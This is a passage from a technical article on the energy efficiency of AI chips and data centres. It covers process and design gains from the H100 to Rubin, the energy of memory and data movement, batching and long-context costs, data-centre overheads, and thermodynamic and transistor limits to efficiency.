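*Defying Moore* also estimates how much a better process speeds up AI when the design stays the same. Its model divides the running time on the old chip into a share *r*c limited by arithmetic, a share *r*b limited by memory bandwidth and a share *r*l lost to other delays. Each share then shrinks by its own factor *s*:

speedup = 1 ÷ (*r*c/*s*c + *r*b/*s*b + *r*l/*s*l)

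From 12 nm to 3 nm, arithmetic becomes 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many units fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. The model assumes that memory bandwidth does not change. If the other delays shrink by the square root of 6.7, or 2.6, then for a language model with shares of 64%, 26% and 10%,

speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

That is the largest gain in the article for typical AI work. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the gain is at most 1.45. Making the arithmetic infinitely fast would raise the 2.9 figure only to about 3.4, because the chip would still be waiting for data.

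The estimated speedup depends heavily on the assumption about memory. Rubin's memory is nearly six times as fast as the H100's, and assuming a sixfold increase would raise the estimate to almost eightfold. The original estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to what a new logic process contributes alone, but too low as a forecast for new chips. It also covers only speed, not energy use.

The article then describes Galileo, a specialised 12 nm chip design that omits the large register files and other general-purpose parts of a GPU. In simulation, one version ran models 2.5 times as fast as the 7 nm A100 and trained them 2.2 times as fast, with six to seven times the energy efficiency. A larger version ran models 1.4 times as fast as the H100 and trained them 1.1 times as fast, with three to four times the energy efficiency.

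Nobody has built these versions of Galileo, so the comparison is between a simulation and real GPUs. The larger version and the H100 model it was compared with are both rated at 350 watts. If both drew that much, a chip 1.4 times as fast would be 1.4 times as efficient, so the higher figure must rest on an estimate that Galileo draws much less. Galileo was also slower than the H100 at training BERT, the only language model in the test set, because the H100 could use FP8. The study gives good reason to think that GPUs waste energy because they are general-purpose, but its exact ratios are uncertain.

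### NVIDIA's own account of its gains

In 2023 Dally calculated that NVIDIA's chips had become about 1,000 times as fast at running AI models over ten years, and NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* explains why. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the calculation to the B200, a Blackwell chip.

| Cause | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
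| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger dies | – | 2 |
| All causes multiplied | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Dally rounds the second total to 5,000. Power rose about fourfold over the same period, so efficiency improved by a factor of 1,250.

Both totals include multiplications skipped through structured sparsity, which requires half of the weights in each small group to be zero. Chu and colleagues write that programmers mostly ignored the feature because it made models less accurate. Without it, the efficiency gain is about 625-fold. Dividing by 32 to remove the gain from number formats leaves roughly 20-fold over 12 years, or 28% a year. This estimate is approximate because Dally's factors describe speed rather than energy efficiency. Much of the remaining gain came from matrix instructions.

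Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to give a further tenfold improvement over the B200 when combined, but gave no date. If smaller number formats can contribute at most a factor of two, sparsity and data movement would together have to contribute at least a factor of five.

### H100, Blackwell and Rubin at equal formats

Comparing chips in the same number format shows how much of an efficiency gain comes from better engineering rather than from using fewer bits per number. The rates below are for dense computation. Those for Rubin come from NVIDIA, and those for Blackwell come from 3DTested's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps*. The Blackwell column describes the GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. According to a specification page by Sun, that GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts.

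| Trillion operations per joule | H100, 700 W | Blackwell, 1,200 W | Rubin, 2,300 W | Rubin compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| FP8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 2.7 times |
| FP4 | – | 8.3 | 15.2 | – |

In FP8, efficiency rose by 47% from the H100 to Blackwell and by 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. These gains match the SemiAnalysis figures cited in gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026). Rubin would appear up to 28% more efficient at its 1,800-watt setting, but it probably cannot sustain its peak rates at that power.

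In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin at full power is less efficient than Blackwell. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the width of the matrix units only for FP8 and FP4, because it expects most work to move to those formats. NVIDIA also favored low-precision arithmetic in Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 update to Blackwell, which does 50% more FP4 operations a second than the original. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* attributes the increase to giving up some higher-precision units.

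The choice of format therefore changes the apparent rate of progress between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026:

| Comparison | Gain over four years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 1.2 | 5% |
| FP8 on both | 2.7 | 28% |
| FP8 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 5.4 | 52% |
| FP16 on the H100, Rubin's advertised FP4 rate | 15 | 98% |

The last row uses NVIDIA's figure of 50,000 trillion operations a second, which assumes that Rubin can skip many zeros in the data. Unlike older GPUs, Rubin finds zeros as it runs rather than forcing numbers to zero, so skipping them should not reduce accuracy. Rubin's actual speed depends on how many zeros a model produces, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers are sceptical of the advertised figure.

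The H100 and Blackwell use versions of the same process, so most of the 47% FP8 gain came from design. Rubin moved to N3P. If that saved 30% of the power, the process accounts for a factor of 1.43 in Rubin's gain and design for the remaining 1.28. Design would then have contributed a factor of about 1.9 over the four years, more than the process did, even though NVIDIA also raised Rubin's clock speed by 25%, which increases energy use.

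The energy efficiency of complete systems can improve much more than that of their arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that racks of Blackwell Ultra chips deliver up to ten times the performance per watt of the H100 generation when running the large language model Kimi K2.6. At 1,400 watts, Blackwell Ultra's FP4 peak is about 3.8 times as efficient as the H100's FP8 peak. The remaining factor of 2.6 has to come from software, faster memory and better connections between chips, which keep the arithmetic units from waiting for data.

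## Energy spent on moving data

Rubin uses about 0.13 picojoules for each FP4 multiply-add. Fetching the 4-bit weight from HBM takes about 20 picojoules, at around 5 picojoules a bit, which is about 150 times as much. A chip can save most of that energy by using each weight many times per fetch, or by keeping the weight closer to the arithmetic units.

### What it costs to move a bit

To send a bit, a circuit has to charge or discharge the whole length of a wire. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the capacitance of on-chip wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. At 0.75 volts, changing the bit on a one-millimetre wire therefore takes

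½ × (0.2 × 10⁻¹² farads) × (0.75 volts)² ≈ 0.056 × 10⁻¹² joules

Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy spent on moving data, because the wires' capacitance per millimetre stays nearly the same and large dies are as wide as ever. Ho and colleagues estimate that an FP16 operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and that sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 picojoules. Moving a 16-bit number across the chip therefore takes about 64 times as much energy as the operation itself.

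A bit from HBM travels farther. The memory die opens a row of cells, then sends the bit along its own wires, down through the stack and across to the adjacent processor. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, a proposal for an inference chip, estimate that opening the row takes 0.18 picojoules and moving the bit from the stack to the processor takes 0.25. HBM3E uses 3.44 picojoules per bit in total, and most of the remaining 3.0 goes to the wires inside the stack.

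Other sources give different totals. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts HBM3E at about 3 picojoules a bit. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a read-intensive test on three NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The memory drew 248 watts per GPU, about 35% of the GPU's power limit, while delivering 4.52 trillion bytes a second, which works out to 6.9 picojoules a bit. For HBM4, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives 40 watts for a stack that delivers 1.638 trillion bytes a second, or 3.1 picojoules a bit.

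| Path | Picojoules per bit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM | 0.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| Across a processor chip | 0.6 | Ho and colleagues |
| HBM3E | 3 | Wu and colleagues |
| HBM3E, measured on the H200 | 6.9 | Olgun and colleagues |
| HBM4 | 2.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| HBM4 | 3.1 | Ma and Patterson |
| HBM4, modelled | 6.2–6.7 | Olgun and colleagues |
| LPDDR5X, the memory in phones and laptops | 5 | Wu and colleagues |
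| GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards | 5.6 | Wu and colleagues |

The GPU sensor's reading may include energy used by circuits that the lower estimates leave out. The modelled HBM4 figure looks high for at least one chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño can read 15.4 trillion bytes a second and has a 700-watt limit. At 6.7 picojoules a bit, its memory alone would draw about 825 watts, so the memory must use less energy per bit or run below full speed. The examples below use 5 picojoules a bit.

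The energy also depends on the data, because a wire uses switching energy only when its bit changes. In tests on 36 older HBM2 chips, Olgun and colleagues found that switching all the wires of one internal bus raised power by 29% compared with holding them constant.

HBM is gradually becoming more energy-efficient. TrendForce's *SK hynix Ships 12-High HBM4E Samples, Boosts Bandwidth to 16Gbps* (2026) reports that HBM4E is over 20% more power-efficient than the previous version. The interface circuits on the processor's side are improving faster. Tom's Hardware reports that they use 6 watts to move 1.2 trillion bytes a second with HBM3E and 9 watts to move 3 trillion with HBM4E, a fall from about 0.63 to 0.38 picojoules per bit.

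### One token from a 70-billion-parameter model

A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights occupies 2.8 × 10¹¹ bits, ignoring the shared scales. Reading them all once, as the chip must for each token, takes

2.8 × 10¹¹ bits × 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 1.4 joules

The arithmetic takes two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ in all. The revised B0 version of Jalapeño has a peak of 13.4 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.9 × 10¹³ per joule. At that rate the arithmetic takes about 0.0074 joules, and reading the weights takes 190 times as much energy.

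If the chip serves *B* requests together, it reads the weights once and uses them for *B* tokens:

energy per token ≈ 1.4/*B* + 0.0074 joules

At 190 requests, reading and arithmetic each take about 0.0074 joules per token, and their total is 95 times lower than for a single request. Going from 190 to 1,000 requests saves only another 40%, because most of the remaining energy goes to arithmetic. The number of requests at which reading and arithmetic take equal energy depends on the memory. It would be about 114 if reading took 3 picojoules a bit, and 262 if it took 6.9.

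When the chip serves about 200 requests at once, its arithmetic also takes about as long as reading the weights. Jalapeño's memory could deliver these weights 440 times a second, and during each delivery the chip could do the arithmetic for about 218 tokens. With fewer requests, its arithmetic units would have to wait for the next delivery.

Batching works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 190 tokens gives each expert about six tokens on average.

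### Why long contexts undo part of the saving

The chip also has to read the key-value cache, which stores data the model has computed from the conversation so far. Each request has its own cache, so one read can't serve several users. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that a 16-bit cache for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 1.3 billion bytes at a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 billion at 128,000. At 5 picojoules a bit, reading the cache for each new token takes about 0.05 joules at the shorter context and 1.7 joules at the longer one, where it uses more energy than reading all the weights.

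| Context | Joules per token, one request | Joules per token, 190 requests | Saving from batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1.41 | 0.015 | 95-fold |
| 4,000 tokens | 1.46 | 0.068 | 21-fold |
| 128,000 tokens | 3.13 | 1.73 | 1.8-fold |

These figures leave out the comparatively small amount of arithmetic done on the cache. Memory capacity is also an obstacle. The caches for 190 requests at 128,000 tokens each would take up 8.2 trillion bytes, which would need 29 Rubin GPUs with 288 billion bytes of memory each.

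Developers can shrink the cache. In the Llama model, several parts of the attention mechanism already share each set of cached numbers, and storing each number in four bits instead of 16 would cut the 1.7 joules to 0.43. Patel and Singh describe multi-head latent attention, a method used by DeepSeek that compresses the cache to roughly a tenth of its size in the original design. These changes alter the model, so developers have to check that its answers stay as good.

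### Memory closer to the arithmetic

On-chip SRAM would cut the energy needed to read the weights from 1.4 joules to about 0.03. But the 70-billion-parameter model would fill 137 dies at the 256 million bytes per die that Wu and colleagues assume. SRAM also leaks current, and they put its background power at 10 to 50 watts per billion bytes, against less than 0.1 for HBM. Holding this model would take 350 to 1,750 watts even when idle. SRAM would save energy overall only if the system read all the weights at least 250 to 1,300 times a second. Each reading gives every user one token, so SRAM suits services that need very fast replies.

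Cerebras and Groq designed chips that relied entirely on SRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon grew too large for these chips, and both companies had to add external memory. NVIDIA now combines SRAM and external memory by pairing Rubin GPUs with Groq processors that hold a total of 128 billion bytes of SRAM.

Stacking SRAM dies on the processor would add capacity without lengthening the wires, but it would make the chip harder to cool. Wu and colleagues used simulation to search for the best combinations of processor and memory. Including stacked SRAM and high-bandwidth flash, a dense but slower kind of memory, in the search yielded 1.71 times as many tokens per joule as limiting it to memory already on sale.

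Another option is to put some of the arithmetic in the base die at the bottom of an HBM stack. Ma and Patterson estimate that this shorter path would cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth, which would reduce the 1.4 joules to between 0.5 and 0.7. Heat is again the difficulty, and they suggest running the base die's arithmetic at a low clock speed and voltage, since generating tokens requires little arithmetic. Putting processors inside the memory dies would save still more power, but software would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 million bytes that rarely exchange data, and logic made with the manufacturing process for memory is slow and uses a lot of power.

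Adiletta and colleagues instead propose making each HBM stack much smaller, because most of its energy goes into long internal wires. They estimate that a 768-megabyte stack would use 1.45 picojoules per bit; HBM3E uses 2.4 times as much. The smaller stack would cost 1.8 times as much per byte as HBM3E but provide five times the bandwidth per dollar. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 46 of these stacks, and no one makes them yet.

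HBM already sits as close to the processor as side-by-side packaging allows. Each HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor. According to SemiAnalysis, it needs an interposer because an ordinary circuit board can't carry that many. The length of the die's edge limits how many stacks can fit. An HBM4 stack takes up about 15 millimetres of edge, so a full-size die has room for two on each of its 33-millimetre sides. Rubin has two such dies and eight stacks.

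### Links between chips

Large models need many chips, which have to exchange data several times for every token. To send data through copper at high speed, a chip combines many slow signals into a few fast ones, then corrects for distortion from the copper. The correction takes more energy as the link gets longer. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) puts the total at about 5 picojoules per bit for a one-metre cable, roughly the longest that works at 200 billion bits per second per lane.

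Longer links use light. In a conventional optical link, the signal travels 15 to 30 centimetres through copper to a plug-in module, where a signal processor cleans it up before a laser sends it on. Co-packaged optics puts the optical parts beside the chip, which removes the need for the signal processor. NVIDIA claims that this cuts the power of a port carrying 1.6 trillion bits a second from 30 to 9 watts, according to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain*, which is equivalent to a fall from 19 to 5.6 picojoules a bit. SemiAnalysis puts the saving at more than 50% and says many companies hope for 80%.

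How much energy co-packaged optics saves depends on what it replaces. Some plug-in modules already leave out the signal processor and rely on the sending chip, which then uses 4.5 to 6 picojoules a bit. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) finds that co-packaged optics is not much better than these modules if the optical parts spread far along the edge of the package. Stacking the optical parts on the chip should use the least energy. NVIDIA plans to put optical links on the GPU package with Feynman in 2028, according to Counterpoint Research. The arithmetic will remain electronic, unlike in optical computing.

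Within a rack, better links save little energy directly. Jalapeño can send 6.4 trillion bits a second to other chips, which takes 32 watts at 5 picojoules a bit. Halving the energy per bit would save about 2% of the chip's power. The larger benefit of optical links is their reach, because a model spread over more chips has more memory and can serve bigger batches.

### Software that keeps the chip busy

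Adiletta and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights on four H100s, serving 32 requests at a time. The GPUs drew 90% of their rated power while processing the prompts (prefill) and 34% while generating the replies (decode). During decode, they used only 32% of their memory bandwidth. If both decode figures hold at once, each GPU used about 28 picojoules per bit read from memory, four times what the H200's memory uses. Much of the difference is power that the rest of the chip drew while it waited.

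A GPU spends time waiting for each small program to start, for the first data to arrive from memory, and for results to be exchanged with other GPUs. Programmers can reduce this waiting by merging many small programs into one and requesting data before the chip needs it, but they have to redo much of this work for each new chip and model.

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its weights. If the large model accepts three tokens per reading, the energy per token for reading its weights falls to a third. Shan and colleagues say the technique cuts the cost per token three- to fivefold. It works best with few requests at a time, because large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy and wrong guesses waste energy.

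Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, each set up for its own task. They then have to send every cache across the network, and some chips sit idle when the mix of requests changes. OpenAI decided against this for Jalapeño.

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a new format that lets Rubin read fewer bits by storing each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Including the tables, the format takes 3.125 bits per weight, 31% less than NVFP4. The chip still multiplies in FP8, so the format saves energy on reading but not on arithmetic. Each table covers 512 weights, whereas NVFP4 sets a new scale every 16, and accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the table values.

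### Jalapeño and Rubin on real models

Shan and colleagues reported Jalapeño's first benchmark results in August 2026. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. The chips ran three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS) without speculative decoding, on single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored as well as they did on NVIDIA chips.

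Serving one user, Jalapeño generated more than 700 tokens a second with DeepSeek R1 and about 1,400 with GPT-OSS. It produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt with GPT-OSS as the best result for GB200, NVIDIA's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. The advantage was more than 50-fold when GB200 served a single user. Jalapeño also beat Rubin's published results for tokens per megawatt with DeepSeek R1, although Rubin used speculative decoding.

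Much of the gain probably comes from moving data less. Each group of cores has its own part of the HBM nearby, and OpenAI places weights and caches there so that they rarely cross the chip. A GPU sends its memory requests through a more complicated network. The drawback is that Jalapeño has to predict which data it will need, and OpenAI uses its Codex software to find programs that do this well.

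The Rubin results come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis has not verified them. CoreWeave also used DeepSeek R1, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It ran the model in FP4, with speculative decoding and separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with SemiAnalysis's measurements of Blackwell systems.

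| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's output per megawatt compared with GB300 |
|---|---|
| up to 100 | about 2 times |
| 200 | about 4 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times |

The article's introduction gives 5.4 times as Rubin's advantage over GB200, but its detailed comparison uses that figure for GB300, the rack of Blackwell Ultra chips. GB200 can't reach 300 tokens a second for each user, and GB300 barely can, which inflates the ratio. CoreWeave's headline figure is higher, ten times at about 150 tokens a second, because it compares Rubin with GB200 running software from 2025.

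At low speeds, with large batches, the roughly twofold gain is close to the 1.8-fold improvement in peak FP4 operations per joule from Blackwell to Rubin. At higher speeds, batches are smaller and memory speed matters more, and Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra's.

Even on Rubin, arithmetic accounts for a tiny part of the energy used at high speed. At 300 tokens a second for each user, the rack produces about 96,000 tokens a second per megawatt, or 10.4 joules per token, including cooling and power losses. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so at Rubin's peak FP4 efficiency, the arithmetic for one output token and its eight accompanying input tokens would take about 0.044 joules, roughly 1/240 of the total.

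Requests of this length don't represent the workloads of AI agents well, because agents work through many turns and build up long contexts. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises a gain of up to 30-fold for Rubin on coding agents. The baseline seems to be the H100's generation, and NVIDIA claims a gain of up to 15-fold for GB300 over that generation. If so, Rubin's gain over GB300 is about twofold.

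### Eight platforms compared

In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared NVIDIA's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's Gaudi, and accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. They modelled the speed and energy use of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a 128,000-token context. Cerebras offered the best trade-off for small batches. For larger batches, the H100, MI300X, TPU and SambaNova chips became competitive. Groq did well at decode only when the team ignored the time its many chips spend exchanging data.

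The team also measured power on most of the platforms while they ran a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Share of rated power | Idle | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% |
| AMD MI300X | 20% | 80% |
| Intel Gaudi | 30% | 45–60% |
| SambaNova | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras | 80% | 100% |

A Cerebras system needs nearly as much power when idle as when working, so it has to stay busy to be efficient. Golden and colleagues calculate that it matches a cluster of 32 H100s in energy per token when it is busy 34% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cerebras and SambaNova, because the team measured those systems' power at the rack but took the GPUs' power from the GPUs' own sensors. Some of the hardware was also old, including a first-generation Gaudi.

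The paper reports that Cerebras uses 34,454 times less energy per byte than the H100 to send data 161 millimetres, which is hard to believe. At the wire capacitance given above, a wire of that length takes about 9 picojoules each time its bit changes, which is no better than a copper cable between chips. The ratio probably reflects how the benchmark ran on the H100. The paper's formula for energy also divides power by time, when it should multiply them.

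### The rest of the data centre

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre full of GB200 systems needs 2.44 watts at its peak for every watt that goes to the GPUs. This is the product of three factors: 1.53 for CPUs, connections and other parts of the servers, 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and power losses.

| Use | Share of power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
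| Rest of the servers | 22% |
| Other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, power losses and lighting | 29% |

The 128 chips in a two-rack Jalapeño system can draw 90 of the 160 kilowatts the system uses, or 56%. The equivalent share in Epoch AI's estimate, before cooling and power losses, is 57%.

Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites a higher GPU share of 50 to 60% for the largest operators' data centres. Differences in cooling could explain this. If cooling and power losses added only 10%, as in the best facilities, Epoch AI's method would give 52%.

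If a new GPU does the same work with half the energy and everything else stays fixed, the data centre uses 1.94 watts instead of 2.44, so its efficiency rises by only 26%. Cooling and power losses should also fall as the GPUs use less power, and the last column accounts for this.

| GPU efficiency rises by a factor of | Data-centre efficiency, all else fixed | Data-centre efficiency, less cooling and power loss |
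|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 2.07 |
| no limit | 1.69 | 2.34 |

The gain is larger if the new GPU does twice the work at the same power. If the CPUs and network can keep up without drawing more power, the whole data centre becomes twice as efficient. But they will usually have to move more data, so the gain is likely to be somewhere in between.

Operators have less to gain from the buildings. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies started in modern cloud data centres, so they can't repeat the large savings that other businesses made by leaving inefficient server rooms. Reducing Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for cooling and power losses to 1.1 would raise efficiency by 27%.

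## The physical limit for conventional transistors

Thermodynamics limits how far engineers can take the savings described so far, but the minimum energy it sets is very low. For each 4-bit operation, the most efficient AI chips of 2026 use about 18 million times the energy that physics requires for erasing one bit. Improvements in practical transistors will stop well above that minimum. The most detailed estimate of their limit, published by Ho and colleagues in 2023, leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement, but it assumes much smaller transistors and much lower voltages than chipmakers now plan.

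### The Landauer limit

A computer erases a bit when it sets the bit to 0 regardless of its earlier value. Ordinary logic does this constantly. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal what the inputs were.

The basic laws of physics never merge two states into one. Anyone who knew the exact state of a system could in principle work out its past. If the circuit no longer records whether the bit was 0 or 1, the difference must survive elsewhere, in the motion of the surrounding atoms. Suppose those atoms could have been in any of *W* arrangements before the erasure. Afterwards there are 2*W* possibilities, *W* for each old value of the bit. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so it rises by

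*k* ln(2*W*) − *k* ln *W* = *k* ln 2

Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature *T* by that amount takes heat of at least *kT* ln 2. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

This is the Landauer limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), by Michael Frank, then at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that experiments have since confirmed it. Frank adds that moving a purely random bit into the surroundings need not raise total entropy, because the bit was already entropy. The unavoidable loss comes from discarding bits that are related to other data, as computed results are.

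### Why reliable switching takes more

A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes pushes the bit over it. In the simplest model, the chance of an error is *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier. When *E* equals the Landauer energy, *kT* ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit carries no information.

The last column below shows the formula's result for a chip like the H100, with 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz, where a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle.

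| Barrier | Joules | Chance of error per switch | Errors on the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 *kT* (Landauer limit) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1/2 | constant |
| 10 *kT* | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 700 trillion a second |
| 30 *kT* | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 million a second |
| 61 *kT* | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | one or two a year |
| 100 *kT* | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically none |

Reliable logic therefore needs roughly ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy, or slightly more. The energy grows only with the logarithm of the required reliability, so a data centre of 100,000 such chips with a barrier of 73 *kT* could have the same total number of errors as a single chip with a barrier of 61 *kT*.

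Frank's *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005) explains why two obvious remedies fail. Cooling the chip lowers *T*, but even an ideal refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the gain. Error-correcting codes allow weaker signals but need more of them, and the limit applies to the total energy of the encoded bit. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) lists reasons a circuit needs more energy than the Landauer limit, including computing quickly, storing bits stably and being built from separate modules.

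In principle, a circuit needs to turn only *kT* ln 2 of the barrier energy into heat. Conventional CMOS turns all of it into heat because it charges and discharges its wires abruptly. Ho and colleagues leave out circuits that recover the energy, which belong to a different kind of computing.

A comparison with the Landauer limit also depends on how many bits a task is assumed to erase. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) puts a four-processor computer only three orders of magnitude above the limit if every transistor discards a bit in every computation, although its own figures give a factor of about 40. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts AI hardware 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times above the limit. It assumes 1.8 joules per token, so its minimum is the energy needed to erase only 6 to 63 bits. That is roughly the information in the token itself and leaves out the billions of multiplications that produced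 it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", so a useful estimate for chips has to start from transistors and wires.

### Energy for transistors

Ho and colleagues add up two kinds of energy for one 4-bit operation:

transistor energy = energy per switch × switches per operation

wire energy = capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

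They give each quantity a low and a high value.

The paper puts the minimum **energy per switch** at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. This estimate starts from a barrier of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules and adds one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. The paper gives the starting figure as *kT* ln 2, but it is *kT*, a difference too small to matter. Earlier papers' estimates of the minimum, from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, all fall within the range. The low end of the range is only about 7 *kT*, at which a transistor would fail about once in 1,400 switches.

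**Switches per operation: 30 to 3,000.** The low value comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers:

| Part | Number | Transistors in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gates | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Full adders | 8 | 28 | 224 |
| Half adders | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Whole multiplier | | | 368 |

Designing the circuit as a whole might save a few transistors, so the paper rounds the count down to 300. Typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch during each clock cycle, which in this case is about 30.

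For the high value, they assume that control circuits and other overheads raise the count from 300 transistors to 3,000, and that nearly all of them switch. Figures for the H100 support this tenfold increase. Dividing its transistor count by its FP16 operations per tick gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. If a third of those serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation uses roughly 49,000, about ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

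### Energy for wires

**Capacitance ranges from 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre.** The high value is today's, and the low value assumes a tenfold reduction, which Ho and colleagues call optimistic. Industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 show almost no change in capacitance, and the 2022 edition projects none for another 15 years. Narrower wires have less capacitance, but their resistance rises faster, so signals slow down. Better insulation between the wires could cut capacitance by at most a factor of about four, because silicon dioxide's dielectric constant is about four and a vacuum's is one. Spreading the wires out would make the chip larger, so signals would take longer to cross it, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle.

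The paper estimates a **wire length** of 12.5 to 190 nanometres for each transistor switched. Its estimate for the H100 is about 240 nanometres, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates on a 3 nm process. This assumes that all 700 watts go into charging wires at 1 volt. A supply of 0.75 volts would raise the estimate to 425 nanometres, but it would fall to about 210 if wires also took only half of the power. The paper then keeps the factor of five and varies the gate spacing. The high value uses the 38-nanometre spacing that the roadmap expects by 2037. The low value uses a transistor 2.5 nanometres wide, which is five times the length of a gate as short as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

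**Wires per operation: 30 to 3,000.** Each transistor that switches charges at least one wire, so this range copies the one for switches.

The range for **supply voltage** is 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The high value is the roadmap's projection. The low value needs a longer explanation because the formula squares the voltage.

### The minimum voltage

Below its threshold, even an ideal transistor needs about 60 millivolts on its gate to change the current tenfold. This follows from the thermal energy of the electrons. Their energies spread over a range of about *kT*, so a small change in the barrier lets only somewhat more or fewer of them across. In the 1970s Richard Swanson and James Meindl showed that an ideal CMOS circuit can still tell a 1 from a 0 at a supply of

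2 × (*kT*/*e*) × ln 2 ≈ 36 millivolts

where *e* is the charge of an electron. (Ho and colleagues print the general formula without its logarithm, but give the right result.)

No one could build a processor that runs at 36 millivolts, because a transistor that is on would carry only about four times the current of one that is off. The ratio is about 46 at 0.1 volts and 2,200 at 0.2 volts. Most transistors on a chip are idle at any moment, so at the lowest voltages their combined leakage uses more energy than switching does. A study cited by Ho and colleagues found that the best trade-off for a 16 × 16 multiplier was at around 0.2 volts. Another study argues for at least 0.5 volts in practice, with 0.2 needed to limit leakage and another 0.3 to deliver enough current. Ho and colleagues chose 0.1 volts as a low value that allows for the multiplier result but rules out 36 millivolts.

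Ho and colleagues' model leaves out leakage. Modern fin-shaped transistors can leak as little as 2 × 10⁻¹³ amperes each, or about 0.01 watts for a chip with 80 billion of them. But those transistors have a threshold suited to ordinary voltages. To run quickly at 0.2 volts, they would need a lower threshold and would leak far more. Chips at the low end of the voltage range would therefore probably have to be slow. Ho and colleagues list leakage at low voltage among the things that later work should model properly.

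### From the ranges to one number

The natural middle of a range that spans several orders of magnitude is the geometric mean of its endpoints, which is the square root of their product.

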